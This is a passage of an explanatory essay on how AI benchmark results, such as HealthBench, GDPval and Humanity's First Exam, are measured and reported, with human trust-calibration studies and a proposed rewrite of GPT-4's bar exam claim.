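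OpenAI now also reports how much time and money a result takes. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch post from September 2026, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI noted that Fable's result left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. A similar note about the comparison group would have helped readers of the 2023 bar exam claim.

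Some developers still report exam scores. OpenEvidence, for example, announced a perfect MedQA score in September 2026. Some tests, such as Agents' Last Exam, are also called exams although no profession uses them.

### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, some with members of the public and others with health workers. The model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it against criteria written for that conversation. In total, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria.

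Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and

score for a reply = points earned / total of all the positive points.

Suppose a conversation about sudden chest pain has three criteria: the reply tells the person to call an ambulance (10 points), explains what to do while waiting (5 points), and suggests that the pain is probably indigestion (−8 points). A reply that only tells the person to call an ambulance scores 10 of the 15 possible points, or 67%. If it also suggests that the pain is probably indigestion, it scores 2 of 15, or 13%.

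The model's overall score is the average for all conversations, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of the replies were safe. One model could average 80 by scoring 80 on every reply, and another by scoring 100 on four replies out of five and 0 on the fifth. The second model would be much more dangerous to rely on.

Another language model, GPT-4.1, does the grading, which makes the test cheap to repeat. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. That standard is reasonable, but not high if doctors often disagree. AI graders can also favor their own answers, as GPT-5.5 did in the survey by Feng and colleagues. Grading against a list of criteria from doctors should leave less room for this than an open choice between two answers.

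When OpenAI released the benchmark, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, then its best model, scored 60%. In the NYU Langone study of June 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best score, 88. Some of the rise may come from differences in method, since the NYU team used only part of the benchmark and different graders.

HealthBench comes closer than MedQA to testing what a patient needs from a chatbot. The model has to write an answer instead of picking one, and it can earn points for asking about something the person left out. But the test ends when the model has replied, so it doesn't measure what the person takes from the reply. In the Oxford trial, participants often failed to pick out a relevant condition after the chatbot had mentioned it.

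### GDPval

For GDPval, released in September 2025, OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turn their own work into tasks. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and the model gets the files a colleague would get. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses but not doctors.

A professional from the same occupation then compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judges whether the model's is better, worse or about as good. OpenAI reports the share of comparisons that the model won or tied. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share at first, at 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

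Comparing a model's work with an experienced professional's is a better basis for a claim about professional work than a bar exam pass. The graders in this comparison also don't know whose work they are judging, unlike the two researchers who graded GPT-4's essays.

A score that counts wins and ties together can be the same for a model that wins 83% of comparisons outright and a weaker one that wins 43% and ties 40%. The score also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. A legal brief could lose because of clumsy formatting or because it cited a case that doesn't exist, and only the false citation could get a lawyer sanctioned.

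Matching professionals on 83% of tasks also doesn't mean that a model can do 83% of their job. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model gets one try. OpenAI acknowledges that much professional work is different, because people have to find out what a client needs and revise their drafts after comments. A lawyer should therefore expect the model to be most useful once the lawyer has worked out what to ask for.

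### Right once and right every time

HealthBench and GDPval both report averages. Humanity's First Exam, a new benchmark from Google DeepMind, measures whether a model consistently gets easy questions right. Kelly (2026) announced it on 24 November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. On the main measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on every one of several attempts.

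The researchers tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. When one success in four attempts was enough, they passed every family. So the leading models can do every kind of task in the test, but not reliably. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

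Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas also writes that the best model still gets one in thirteen easy questions wrong. That is a misreading, because the 7.6% is the share of question families the model failed. A model fails a family if it gets a single answer wrong, so its failure rate on individual questions is much lower.

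Small error rates matter because they add up. Suppose that a model answers each question correctly 99% of the time and that its errors are independent of one another. The chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so about 63% of runs of 100 questions contain at least one error. With 99.9% accuracy, about 10% of runs would. For a lawyer who files a brief with 100 citations, 99% sounds excellent, but most such briefs would contain a bad citation.

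The 63% figure is correct only if errors are independent, and the results for Humanity's First Exam suggest that they aren't. Four attempts at each of four questions make 16 answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. Someone who mostly asks about a model's strong areas will see bad runs less than 63% of the time, while someone who works in one of its weak areas may see errors constantly. Users therefore need to know where the errors are as well as how many there are.

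*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers on this benchmark, including 31% for misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% for miscounting objects. More than half of the questions include an image. A model is probably more reliable at reading contracts than its score here suggests, but users have good reason to be careful when it reads charts or photographs of a rash.

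The test also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure would look absurd to people. They were looking for questions on which human projection would mislead people most, so the test is useful for finding weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of how often a user will meet one. With 136 families, the margin of error on a score of 92.4% is roughly four or five points, so small differences in rank mean little.

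### When a combined score hides the difference

Some organizations combine many benchmark scores into one number, which is convenient for readers but omits each model's strengths and weaknesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on one such index. A reader who saw only the ranking might choose Fable for every task.

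The separate results show why that could be a mistake. Fable did better on physics reasoning and factual knowledge, but GPT-6.2 Astra led on a benchmark of scientific research work. Astra also led on Agents' Last Exam and on a human-graded test of building interactive 3D experiences, where it scored 1318 to Fable's 1271.

Models with nearly the same index score can also differ in cost. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra but cost about 15% as much per task. A law firm choosing between models would learn more from trying them on a few of its own past cases than from any of these rankings.

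The wording of a launch post can be as broad as a combined score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards", which a reader could easily take as a claim about the overall quality of the work. Newsroom America's summary of the launch describes a narrower change, in which the model follows templates and a field's conventions more closely. A report can follow both and still miss the main finding.

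### Telling users where an AI is weak

Even a perfect measurement helps only if people use it well. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of describing an AI's accuracy to the people working with it. In the study, 272 American adults read facts about real Californians, such as their age, education and job, and predicted whether each person earned more than $80,000. They did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

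One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from an AI that was right in 80% of cases. One of these four saw only the predictions. Another also learned the AI's overall accuracy, a third its confidence in each prediction, and the fourth its accuracy for similar people.

The researchers chose the AI's mistakes so that the extra information about the case was a fair warning in half of them and misleadingly reassuring in the other half. The last three columns show the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to the group that saw only its predictions.

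| Information given with the prediction | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, fair warning | AI wrong, false reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in this case | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People working alone made the correct decision 78.0% of the time. Only the two groups with information about each case did significantly better, and their gain was modest, about one or two more correct decisions out of 40. But they beat the 80% they would have scored by always following the AI, so they evidently overruled it in some cases where it was wrong.

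Overall accuracy is the closest of these to an exam score, and it didn't significantly improve decisions. It seems to have made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions were not statistically significant. An exam score would probably help even less, because a bar exam tests a different task from the one a lawyer has in mind, while the 80% in this study described the task participants were doing. However, participants got feedback after every decision, so they could learn the AI's accuracy themselves, which made the stated figure less useful.

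Information about individual cases helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. When the AI was confident but wrong, the odds that people followed it were 2.8 times as high if they saw its confidence score as if they saw no such information. Describing its accuracy for similar people seemed to do less harm, with odds 1.9 times as high. Behzad and colleagues conclude that this description calibrates trust slightly better than a confidence score, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, and the group shown confidence scores made slightly more correct decisions. The safer conclusion is that both kinds of information are worth giving if they are accurate.

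### Warning people about limitations

A second experiment looked at what people learn before they start using a system, which is closer to reading an announcement. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes how 418 British adults judged an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. For each of 15 photographs, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a rating of the score's reliability, and a heat map of the areas that influenced the score. They then rated their trust in the prediction from 0 to 100 and estimated its accuracy. The most accurate tenth of participants earned a bonus.

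Before the task, the researchers gave five groups different introductions:

- no examples of the AI's predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal, even though the patient's skin was the same

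The researchers expected the last group to have the best-calibrated trust. A demonstration like this should make people more cautious, because anyone photographing a mole at home will get the angle or the light slightly wrong. Participants in that group did notice the message, averaging 3.99 out of 5 on a check of whether it had got through, compared with 3.40 in the other groups.

However, the people who were shown the AI's limitations didn't become more cautious. Their average trust in individual predictions was about 73 out of 100, compared with about 71 in the group that saw the same kind of examples without the demonstration, and the difference wasn't significant. Trust was significantly lower, at about 67, in the group that saw no examples.

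The examples may have caused that increase rather than the warning, since the last group received both. A company that admits a weakness may also seem more honest, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Ventura and colleagues report that disclosing limitations was the only introduction that reliably affected calibration. That result comes from a comparison with the group that saw no examples, and the effect on trust in individual predictions was significant on only three of the six performance measures they tried. It doesn't show that a warning improves calibration when people already have the same examples.

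The predictions participants saw mattered far more than the introduction. The researchers had divided the photographs into five sets, with different mixtures of right and wrong predictions. On average, the set that people happened to get accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. Participants' calibration did not improve over the fifteen cases. Unlike participants in the income experiment, they never learned whether a prediction had been right.

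These are only two experiments, on skin photographs and income, and neither used a language model. They suggest that a general score or warning at the start does little, while accurate information at each decision helps somewhat. For an AI legal assistant, that might mean marking each citation the system couldn't find in a database, as well as stating on the website that it can make mistakes.

### Recommendations for benchmarks

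Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks ends with eight recommendations for people who build tests of language models. The second column shows how each applies to a bar exam claim.

| Recommendation | For a bar exam score |
| --- | --- |
| Define what the test measures | Say whether the claim is about knowledge of law or about legal practice |
| Measure only that | Check whether the prompt or answer format changed the score |
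| Use a representative set of tasks | Include the kinds of questions on which models are known to slip |
| Admit the limits of reused material | Say that the questions were written to test people |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some questions private and search the training data for the rest |
| Compare models statistically | Give a margin of error |
| Analyze the errors | Say which subjects and kinds of task went worst |
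| Justify the test's validity | Show evidence that the score predicts legal work |

Only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 32% included a comparison with people, and 31% included one with a more realistic setting. Most (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

A missing statistical comparison is the easiest of these gaps to fix, because it needs no new data. Such a comparison would have shown that OpenEvidence's lead over GPT-4 in 2023 could be due to chance. Evidence that a score predicts real work is the hardest to produce, and most exam claims lack it.

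Humanity's First Exam follows several of the recommendations. It tests variations of the same question, gives confidence intervals and includes an analysis of errors. Its makers also keep 432 of the 544 questions private. This creates a problem because outsiders can't inspect most of the test, and Google is ranking its own models along with its rivals'. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes testing proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments, which may be a way around this. Presumably this hides the questions from the developer and the inside of the model from the tester.

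The recommendations come from expert judgment about how tests go wrong. Bean and colleagues didn't examine whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations better predict performance on real work, or whether readers draw better conclusions from their results. They reviewed papers from academic conferences up to 2024, so their percentages may not describe the tests that developers run themselves. A benchmark can meet every recommendation and still have its results reported in a misleading headline, because its builders rarely write the announcement.

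### Rewriting the bar exam claim

In 2023 OpenAI ranked GPT-4's result on the simulated bar exam "around the top 10%" of candidates. With what researchers have found since, a fuller version could read:

> In tests published in March 2023, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that used the exam. We estimate that it did better than about 62% of first-time test takers overall, but only about 42% on writing. The writing figure is uncertain because two of the researchers graded the answers and knew that GPT-4 had written them. They also gave it the essay questions one part at a time, which isn't done for human candidates. We did not test whether GPT-4 can find court decisions, question a client or keep track of deadlines. We recommend that anyone using it for legal work read every case it cites before relying on it.

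OpenAI couldn't have written all of this at the time, because Martínez hadn't yet estimated the percentile for first-time candidates. But the Illinois charts already showed that the same score ranked much lower in July than in February. OpenAI could have reported both percentiles, or only the score.

The paragraph is also too long for a headline, and many people read only the headline. "GPT-4 passes simulated bar exam with a slightly above-average score" would fit. A company would presumably hesitate to use it because it is less exciting than "top 10%", but it is accurate without a caveat further down. A misleading headline can create legal trouble even if the text below it is correct.

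The evidence for the different parts of the rewrite varies:

| Part of the claim | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Comparison group | Argument. The percentile has no clear meaning without it, but no experiment has tested how readers respond to it. |
| Test conditions | Argument. Martínez showed that the prompt affected GPT-4's multiple-choice score, but not that readers make use of such details. |
| Weakest part | Some experimental support. Information about strengths and weaknesses improved decisions when people saw it for each case, but nobody has tested a single statement in advance. |
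| What was not tested | Argument. In the closest experiment, adding a demonstration of limitations made no significant difference to trust. |
| What to check | Mostly argument. The advice follows from the errors that courts have found in filings. |

The last part is probably the most useful to a reader, because it recommends an action instead of an adjustment in trust. A lawyer who looks up every citation will catch an invented case even if the headline gave them far too high an opinion of GPT-4. Related research offers some evidence that changing what people do can work. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI when they had to commit to their own answer before seeing its advice. An AI legal assistant could similarly prompt lawyers to write down the main issues in a case before it shows them its own list.

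The other parts are still worth including, even if most readers ignore them. Martínez could correct the percentile because the researchers had published how they ran and graded the exam, and readers need the same details to decide whether to believe a claim.
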